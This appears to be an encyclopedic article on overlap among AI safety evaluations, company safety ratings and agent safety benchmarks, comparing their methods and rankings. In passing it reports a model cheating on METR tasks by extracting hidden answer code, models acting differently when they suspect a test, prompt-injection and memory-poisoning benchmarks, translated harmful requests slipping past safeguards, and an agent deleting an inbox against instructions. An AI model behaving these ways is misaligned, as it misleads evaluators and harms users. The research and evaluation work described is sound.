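# Duplication among AI safety organisations that build similar evaluations and ratings

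## AI safety evaluations, ratings and the ways they can overlap

AI safety assessment covers how much harm an advanced AI system could do and how well the company that built it manages the danger. Most of it focuses on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms are severe, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or people losing control of the systems. Nonprofits, government institutes, universities and the companies themselves all do this work, and they often test the same models or read the same company documents. Outside testers in particular tend to be short of staff, money and computing power, so it matters whether a second assessment of the same thing is a useful check or a waste.

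### Testing a model and rating a company

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, run to learn about a risk. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it access to a simulated corporate network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

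The two institutes also ran a benchmark called ExploitBench. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University made ExploitBench from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Because the benchmark is public, other groups can test other models on the same tasks and compare their results with Kimi K3's 32%.

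A rating is a published grade or score for an AI company's safety practices; some raters call theirs an index or a scorecard. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, using company documents, press reports and the institute's survey of the companies. Among other things, they considered whether employees can safely report their concerns, which no test of a model could reveal. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the technology news site eWeek told readers who might choose a product by the grades that a rating does not certify any model as safe. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Ratings and evaluations still overlap. The index counts results from several public benchmarks, so a flaw in a benchmark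 can affect a company's grade.

Much of what raters read consists of safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. A framework might name a dangerous capability and the protections the company will add once a model has it. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California now requires large developers to publish one, and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

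A third-party evaluator is a body outside the AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. What it can find out depends heavily on its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for deeper outside inspection of AI companies, observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Companies that give evaluators more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Evaluators that rely on the same public documents share the same blind spots, however many evaluators there are. Even with good access, evaluators can draw only modest conclusions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which looks back on its first year, UK AISI judged the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

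Organisations use the word "evaluation" differently, which can make two pieces of work look more alike than they are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), through which government institutes cooperate, uses it for a set of tasks that testers present to a model. In a footnote, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that others call such a set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that operates it, which includes ratings. If two groups have both "evaluated" a company, one may have run automated questions on its model for a week while the other read its policies.

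### Who does the work

METR, a nonprofit that tests models, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. Apollo Research, which also tests models, specialises in scheming, meaning AI that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. It began as a nonprofit, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and would also build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026). Among government bodies, UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and NAAIMES brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI's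 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The raters include the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Academics mostly contribute benchmarks, such as ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon or the HELM safety tests from Stanford. The companies also test their own models and publish the results in "system cards", which often cite outside findings.

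The field has become crowded only recently. In a 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis argued that METR was the only reputable third party developing safety audits of leading models, leaving aside work on whether a model's goals match those of its users. The group counted UK AISI among the early-stage efforts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described safety benchmarks as expanding and government-backed institutes as spreading to more countries.

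### Kinds of overlap

Overlap means that two or more groups assess the same thing, whether or not the repetition is wasteful. The kind of overlap depends on which parts of their assessments match: the subject (a model, a company or a document), the question about that subject, the method, or the evidence to which the assessors apply the method.

Two evaluations may share a subject but address different questions. In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and its *About Apollo* lists this work under detecting scheming. METR also published a report on what o1 could do when working autonomously. A model can be good at long tasks and show no sign of scheming, or the reverse, so neither report could replace the other.

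Two groups may also study the same question with different methods. For example, UK AISI describes several ways to test whether a model would help a novice cause harm. Automated question sets give broad coverage within days but do not mirror real use. Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model, examines fewer scenarios in more depth. A human uplift study is slow and compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. If one group runs the question set and another runs the uplift study, they overlap on the question, but their methods have different weaknesses.

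Groups duplicate work when they apply the same method to the same evidence. For example, two teams might each spend a month copying the same commitments from the same safety frameworks into nearly identical spreadsheets. Usually only part of a project is duplicated, since the teams may go on to do different things with their spreadsheets.

Two teams that run the same test on an AI model may not be collecting the same evidence, because a model can behave differently each time testers run it. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Another laboratory that copied every setting and made ten more attempts would therefore add data, whereas a second team that reread a policy document would only see the same words again.

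Replication is repeating an assessment on purpose to check the first result. It can look just like duplicated work from the outside, but replicators know the first result, decide beforehand how large a gap would count as disagreement, and follow up any gap they find. NAAIMES guidance recommends a light version as routine, in which evaluators compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones and investigate large discrepancies. It recommends this because computing providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, for example through faulty configuration, and overall scores may not show it.

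Organisations can also overlap by working on the same unsolved problem. For example, models sometimes act differently when something in the input suggests a test. Testers can notice this when a model says it suspects a test, but measuring awareness that a model does not express is still an open research problem. If four groups try four ideas for measuring it, they share the same research question, but none has a finished assessment that another could duplicate. They are still looking for a method, and most of the ideas may fail. UK AISI sees "immense and compound value" in approaching the problems of evaluation from several angles, but it also chooses its testing areas partly to avoid duplicating efforts elsewhere. These positions are compatible if the first applies to research on methods and the second to testing with methods that already work, though the institute does not make that distinction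 itself.

### Three hard cases

These definitions are tidy, and real projects are less so. Three invented cases put some strain on them.

Two groups can rate the same AI safety policy without answering the same question. One test is whether both scores can be right at once. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that passes a certain danger threshold, unless a competitor has already released a similar one. Group A checks the policy against a list of good practices from aviation and nuclear power, finds a threshold and a matching response, and gives a high score. Group B asks whether the promise would bind the company when keeping it became expensive, and gives a low score because of the exception. If A's score means only that the policy contains a threshold, and B's means only that the company could escape the promise, then both can be right and a reader learns two things. If both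 groups offer their score as the answer to "how good is this policy?", they have used different methods on one question and they disagree.

Published criteria can be hard to place on either side of that line. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven broad criteria. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI applied 65 narrow ones and expected that frameworks with high scores on these would also score well on broader rubrics. If they are right, the two sets of criteria are closer to different methods than to different questions. Either way, groups A and B both had to do the reading, so that work was duplicated. Both also assumed that the company follows its policy. Independence is the degree to which two assessors' errors are unrelated, and it is low here in one important respect, because both scores mislead readers about how the company behaves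 if its staff ignore the policy.

Two groups can also run the same test on the same model with different prompting. Suppose Group A gives the model each task in one plain sentence, and the model solves 20% of them. Group B spends a week refining its instructions and gets 60%. NAAIMES distinguishes how testers obtain answers from how they score them. On this view, scoring should always be comparable, but prompting may vary with the purpose. If both groups want to know the most the model can do, they have used different methods to answer the same question, and nobody should average their results to 40%. The model can do at least 60%, provided that Group B refined its instructions on different tasks from the ones it reported. If Group A wanted to know what a casual user would get, the groups were answering different questions, and 20% is still a valid answer to Group A's.

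Groups that run "the same test" can also differ in more than their prompts. METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and added that the wording of prompts can influence how often a model cheats. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use also changes its measured capability. When government institutes ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, UK AISI explained that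 they cared more about such questions of method than about the scores, because earlier exercises had shown how much small changes could affect the results. If two groups use different settings and don't record them, a gap between their scores is nearly impossible to interpret, and the second run is of little use as a replication.

The last case is a hypothetical investors' association that takes a published rating, turns the letter grades into traffic-light colours and sends them to pension funds. The association gathers no evidence and asks no question of its own, but it doesn't duplicate the work either, because it repeats none of the steps. The case falls outside all five kinds of overlap because there is still only one assessment, now with two publishers. The copy may be well worth making if the pension funds would never have seen the original. It does harm when readers mistake it for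 a second opinion, since it repeats any error in the original.

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, but left all the scoring to its own panel. This partial copying saved the institute a good deal of duplicated work but reduced its independence somewhat, because a gap in SaferAI's evidence could now affect both sets of scores.

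### What a second assessment adds and displaces

Whether an overlap is worthwhile depends on the marginal value of the second assessment, meaning the difference it makes when the first already exists. These labels alone are not enough to judge that, because a replication can be pointless if nobody doubted the first result, and a plain repeat can catch a serious mistake.

One way to make this precise is to think of someone with a decision to take, say an official who must decide whether to press a company for stronger safeguards. Let V₁ be the expected value of the decision that the official would take with the first assessment alone, and V₁₂ the expected value with both in hand, averaged over the results that the second might give. Let C be the opportunity cost: the value of the best other use of the people, money or access that the second assessment takes up. The second assessment is worth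 doing when

V₁₂ − V₁ > C.

The left side is zero if no possible result would change the decision. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA, the French institute in the network, similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out who the results are for and which results would change the next step. If the first test put a model far below the level that worries the official, a second test with the same tasks and prompts will probably give a similar result, and the official will do nothing new. A test with much stronger prompting is more likely to change the official's mind. The left side can even be negative for a reader who treats a copied rating as fresh confirmation, because the copy makes the reader more confident without providing new evidence.

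C is harder to see because it consists of work that nobody did. UK AISI's lightest tests take a few days and its most thorough ones several weeks, and time is short before a release. A team that spends those weeks on a risk others have already covered has less time for one that nobody has examined. Sometimes, though, C is close to zero, as when a university group builds a benchmark with a grant that would never have gone to other safety work. Judging a second assessment therefore requires knowing what people learned from it that they hadn't learned from the first, and what the same staff, money and access would otherwise have produced.

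## How far the ratings of AI companies overlap

Five groups have published ratings that cover many of the same AI companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all five, but the ratings assess different things. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest, covering topics from lobbying to whistleblowing. SaferAI scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch concentrates on how companies prepare for extreme risks, such as scheming. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models, whether or not the disclosures are reassuring. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, uses its Seoul Tracker to follow whether companies have kept the promises they made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

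| Rating | What it covers | Evidence | Who scores, and with what weights | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of 9 companies | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results, a company survey | Seven outside experts; six equal domains, no fixed weights within a domain | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Safety frameworks of 12 companies | The text of the frameworks | SaferAI's researchers; 65 weighted criteria in four equal groups | July 2026 |
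| AI Lab Watch | Preparation for extreme risks at 7 companies | Public information | Stein-Perlman; seven categories with weights from 6% to 27% | September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by 13 companies | What companies disclose | Academic researchers; one point per indicator, up to 100 | December 2025 |

The Seoul Tracker has the narrowest scope, and other raters partly cover it. The twelve companies in SaferAI's study are in effect those that kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who carried out the study, name six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute also uses adherence to the Seoul promises as one of its indicators.

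### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The fourth edition of the index, Summer 2026, came out in July and appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. A fifth may be close, since the previous winter edition came out in December.

Institute staff chose companies by consulting a public leaderboard of model performance, looking at which companies were still investing in the most advanced models, and making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. They then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five of the indicators came from the previous edition. The two new ones cover how a company responds to serious incidents involving its products and how it governs military use of its models.

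Most of the evidence is public, but the staff also sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection and the terms on which outsiders test models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had answered the year before, did not.

Five of the seven graders are professors who work on AI, and two are specialists in governance and policy. Each expert read the evidence and gave every company a letter grade in only the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against written standards, so one company's improvement does not lower another's grade. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 standard for safety frameworks, a B meant that the framework prevents catastrophic risks "with a high degree of confidence", a C meant moderate confidence, and a D meant low confidence. The institute averages the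 experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

The experts could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, but the domains count equally, so an indicator tends to count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If an expert weights all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks makes up about 4% of a company's total, and each of the ten on information sharing makes up less than 2%. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether two experts who both gave a C had the same reasons.

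These are the overall grades and scores in the three most recent editions, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
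| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

In Summer 2026 Anthropic led five of the six domains, and OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

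Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report gives the grade as a C in its tables but a C+ in its discussion of the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. DeepSeek's score changed much more, rising from 0.37 to 1.02 and then falling to 0.47 within a year. The panel had six, eight and then seven members in those three editions, and none of them had to use fixed weights, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from anything DeepSeek did.

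### SaferAI's closer look at the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' safety frameworks, but in more detail. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible for this work. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it covers partially, and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

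One researcher made the initial scores for three of the groups and another made those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation or other reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement by SaferAI that it disputes, which it can't do with the index's confidential grades.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. xAI got 16%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a good deal by borrowing from competitors. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place warrants some caution.

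The scores show whether a framework describes a process, but give little indication of whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used system cards and research papers, but the researchers later narrowed the evidence because large companies publish much more than small ones. They also wanted to credit standing commitments, whereas a paper may describe something a company did only once.

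Companies change their policies quickly enough to make ratings of this kind out of date. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 34% should not be read as a score for the current policy. The institute's panel did grade the new policy. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet the average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from a C+ to a B-. The panel had also found it the most detailed framework. A policy can become more detailed and less binding at the same time, and a single letter grade does not show which mattered more to the experts.

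### How the ratings feed one another

The index also uses work from groups other than SaferAI. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute took much of their list of companies' published safety research from AI Lab Watch, then added newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, helped them compare whistleblowing policies.

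The institute also ran no safety benchmarks of its own. It used two Stanford benchmarks, the TrustLLM benchmark, and a collection from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The Stanford benchmarks come from the same centre that produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Other raters borrow too, though less. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch when they report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded danger thresholds set in a draft of the company's framework, and that the final version omitted them.

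The arrangement between the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI used to be closer. In Summer 2025 the institute described its section on safety frameworks as importing SaferAI's assessment. The panellists' grading form showed percentage scores, apparently SaferAI's, on dozens of narrow criteria above the boxes for their own letter grades. The panellists therefore seem to have been able to see another rater's scores when they graded. By 2026 the institute stressed that it left all scoring to its panel.

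### Two reports on one day

The institute and SaferAI both published their ratings on Thursday 17 July 2025. TIME covered them that day as "two new studies", and Google DeepMind gave TIME a single reply to both, saying they did not take all of its safety work into account. On 18 July, Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that SaferAI's report aligned with a similar analysis from the institute. The following week, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) again presented the two reports as having the same message.

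None of these articles mentioned that one report had used the other's assessment. The institute's press release for the index, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), did disclose that the index included SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks. But the institute's newsletter, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), said only that SaferAI's findings were similar to its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. A reader who saw only the newsletter or the news stories would probably have counted the two reports as separate confirmations.

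The published scores allow a rough check of whether the borrowing caused the agreement. The overall score is a plain average of six domains, so multiplying it by six and subtracting the safety frameworks score gives the total for the other five. OpenAI's overall score of 2.10 becomes 12.60. Its C for safety frameworks means a score between 2.0 and 2.3, so its other domains total at least 10.3. Google DeepMind's 1.76 becomes 10.56, and its D+ means a score of at least 1.3, so its other domains total at most about 9.3, which keeps it behind OpenAI. The same calculation leaves all seven companies in their original order, so SaferAI's assessment did not decide the order in the index.

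The two groups also disagreed about how well the companies manage risk. TIME reported that SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". The institute's panel gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks a C, which on its scale means moderate confidence that they would prevent a catastrophe. Someone deciding how hard to press these companies would get a milder warning from the panel, even though both groups had examined much the same evidence.

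### How closely two rankings agree

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch had six companies in common. Their scores use different scales, but the order in which they put the companies can still be compared. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to do this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies without ties, the formula is

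ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

| Company | Index score | Index rank | AI Lab Watch score | AI Lab Watch rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 27% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 17% | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 21% | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 3% | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 5% | 4 | 1 |
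| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 6 | 1% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

This apparently strong agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six companies would match the index's ranking at least this well. But almost anyone who followed the industry in 2025 could have divided these companies into three that published a good deal of safety work (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and three that published little. If two raters agreed on that division and then ordered each group at random, their correlation would average 0.77, never fall below 0.54, and be 0.89 or higher one time in four. The observed correlation is therefore good evidence that both raters could tell the leaders from the rest. It is poor evidence that either could tell OpenAI from Google DeepMind, whose order they disagreed on.

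The raters also shared sources, since both worked mainly from public documents and the index used Stein-Perlman's record of safety research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate than it would be if they had used separate sources.

Five companies appeared that month in the ratings by SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the index. For these five, the index and AI Lab Watch have a correlation of 0.80, and SaferAI's scores, as printed in TIME, have a correlation of 0.70 with each of them. The index thus agreed less with SaferAI, whose assessment it had imported, than with AI Lab Watch. These differences mean little with so few companies, since swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation of 1 to 0.9.

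Much of the gap comes from Meta, which SaferAI ranked third of the five, AI Lab Watch fourth and the index last. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments than Google DeepMind's on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. The other raters also count research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind is stronger. If this explanation is right, both rankings can be correct, because a company with a good policy may do little research, or the reverse.

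The disagreement over Meta and xAI comes instead from how AI Lab Watch weighted its categories. It gave the two companies identical scores in five of its seven categories. In the other two, Meta got 28% for safety research and 0% for sharing information about risks, and xAI got the reverse. Meta came out ahead because Stein-Perlman gave research a weight of 14% and information sharing 8%. Equal weights would have produced a tie, and swapping the two weights would have put xAI ahead, as it was in the index.

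Stein-Perlman's site describes these weights as largely judgement calls. When announcing a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of not feeling great about the numbers and seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman still thought the numbers were much better than any existing substitute. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

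### When raters want different things

A rating that covers only transparency can rank companies very differently from a safety rating. In December 2025, Stanford University (2025) announced new results for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta had fallen from first in 2023 to last, and OpenAI from second to second-to-last. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 out of 100 in a year, although the general decline in scores may be partly due to revised indicators. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second of eight companies for safety.

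This contrast remains when the comparison is limited to the institute's grades for information sharing, where OpenAI was also second, with a B. The two groups look for different information. Stanford CRFM found that OpenAI disclosed none of the basic facts it looks for, such as a model's size, components and architecture. The institute gives credit for publishing a model's standing instructions and intended behaviour, reporting serious incidents and answering the institute's survey. OpenAI can do well on all of these without revealing how large its models are. The two groups therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about OpenAI's transparency without either making a mistake.

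Raters also disagree about how much openness is desirable. AI Lab Watch wants companies to share information about risks and incidents but keep private some research on making models more capable, and expects them to prepare to protect their models from theft by the most capable state attackers. In the transparency index, by contrast, the five companies that let anyone download their models outscored, as a group, the eight that did not, overall and in every domain. Stanford CRFM adds that releasing models openly does not guarantee transparency, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do so and still finished in the bottom half.

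Arguments about what a rating should count began as soon as AI Lab Watch launched in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected that it was presented as covering extreme risks in general but mostly reflected one view of them, in which the main danger is that AI escapes human control. Hendrycks thought it neglected biological risks and credited research on supervising very capable AI several times over. It also seemed to penalise companies for releasing their models openly, which Hendrycks did not think was clearly harmful. Hendrycks doubted that a scorecard with such idiosyncratic criteria would put much social pressure on companies. Stein-Perlman welcomed the feedback but disputed some of the facts. The rebuilt version of July 2025 still gave more weight to preventing models from scheming (21%) than to preventing people from misusing them (12%).

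Hendrycks also wanted companies to get points for having a chief risk officer and an internal audit committee, and for how they behave when legislators propose safety rules. The last suggestion was reasonable, though the Center for AI Safety had an interest in it, having co-sponsored such a bill in California. Checking Stein-Perlman's facts could not have settled the dispute, which was about what deserved points. A separate rating with other criteria at least lets readers see how the choice of criteria affects the results. SaferAI's criteria include risk officers and internal audit, and seven of the twelve companies it rated scored 0% on audit. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they engage with proposed safety laws.

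## How far the tests of AI models overlap

Safety benchmarks have multiplied much faster than ratings of AI companies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 for AI agents alone by March 2026, up from two in 2023. An agent is an AI model that can act as well as write, for example by sending emails, running code or moving money. Different teams built these benchmarks largely independently, so duplicated work would be unsurprising.

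### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Li and colleagues searched academic databases and conference proceedings for benchmarks that test agents, explicitly measure safety and give enough detail for others to repeat them. They classified each by six aspects of its method. The numbers in brackets are counts out of 40.

| Aspect | Most common choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| What pushes the agent towards harm | Malicious content in its surroundings, such as an email or web page (13) | Other agents (9), incentives in the task (8), the agent's own tendencies (6), a harmful request from the user (4) |
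| How realistic the setting is | An isolated test environment (34) | Containers running real tools (4), live systems (1), tools imitated by another AI model (1) |
| What the agent can do | Use a fixed set of tools (26) | Use open-ended tools such as code execution (7), plan with lasting memory (6), only write text (1) |
| How testers score it | Fixed rules (28) | An AI judge (7), a mixture (4), rubrics written by people (1) |
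| What counts as failure | A specific forbidden action (16) | A pattern across many scenarios (11), a harmful end result (10), an underlying tendency (3) |
| Whether it also measures usefulness | No (24) | Yes, separately (12), in a joint score (3), by counting refusals of harmless requests (1) |

The last row matters because an agent that refuses every request looks perfectly safe on a test that ignores usefulness.

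Some groups of benchmarks use very similar methods. In all six that deal specifically with agents' memory, an attacker plants something harmful in material that the agent will later read or remember, and the test uses an isolated environment and checks for a specific bad action. The six still differ, for example in what the attacker is able to do. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can tamper with the agent's memory or reference documents, while MINJA assumes that the attacker can only ask ordinary questions and must get the agent itself to store the harmful material. A company that locked down its database might stop the first attack but still be open to the second, so it could learn something from running both tests.

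Researchers don't always need new tasks to study a new question, either. The SafeAgents study used four existing benchmarks to compare different ways of organising a group of agents. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group with a central coordinator.

The six labels can suggest where duplication is likely, but they cannot measure it, because two benchmarks with identical labels may contain entirely different tasks. Different tasks also make it hard to compare results between benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour. They contrast OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools and in which agents behaved unsafely on 50–86% of risky tasks, with ToolEmu, in which an AI model imitates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. Their argument may be right, but this comparison is weak support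 for it, because the 23.9% is for the safest agent that ToolEmu's makers tested and the two benchmarks used different tasks.

Li and colleagues also recorded which of ten kinds of risk each benchmark mainly tests. Nine benchmarks focus on groups of agents, seven on memory, and six each on privacy and on losing control of an agent. Seven touch on robustness, which includes whether an agent stays equally safe when someone rewords a request, but none focuses on it. One researcher made the initial assignments and three AI models checked them. The models accepted 99.1%, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the assignments are, since the models started from the existing answers.

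The crowded categories have gaps too. When an agent's working memory fills up, it may summarise what came before and lose a safety instruction. Li and colleagues cite a user whose agent deleted their inbox despite being told to confirm before acting. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure. A team would probably contribute more by building a test for it than by devising another attack on agents' memory.

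### Gaps in the wider field

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the closest thing to a general census of such benchmarks. They found that 170 test for familiar risks with prompts or other triggers chosen in advance, while another 33 search for new ways to trigger familiar risks. Five test for problems that other machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, and only two look for problems that nobody had foreseen.

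The tests also use similar methods. Of the 210 tests, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and 143 test a single exchange with the model, even though real conversations often go on much longer. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

The researchers did not compare benchmarks in pairs, so their review doesn't show how many of the 170 are near-copies. A test for racial bias and a test for help with weapons both count as covering familiar risks, but neither could replace the other. The researchers also advise treating their counts as rough, because they classified the benchmarks by hand. Still, judging by the figures, another benchmark of the usual kind will probably share many weaknesses with the existing ones. Its makers may also find it hard to see what is missing, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

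Many benchmarks share a weakness in their coverage of languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts when the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An AI classifier labelled the answers and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rate is uncertain. If the effect is real, several English benchmarks could all have missed it and given this model a clean result.

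### Four benchmarks, twelve models

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues compared the results of twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out openly harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench, which Li and Fung helped create, tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules when under pressure to meet a target.

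These are the results for six of the models. Each figure is a rate of unsafe behaviour, so lower is better.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

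Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

Kendall's W is a standard measure of how far several rankings agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and 0 if they cancel out so completely that every model has the same total when its ranks are added up. For m rankings of n models without ties, the formula is

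W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

A model's total is the sum of its ranks across the benchmarks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total.

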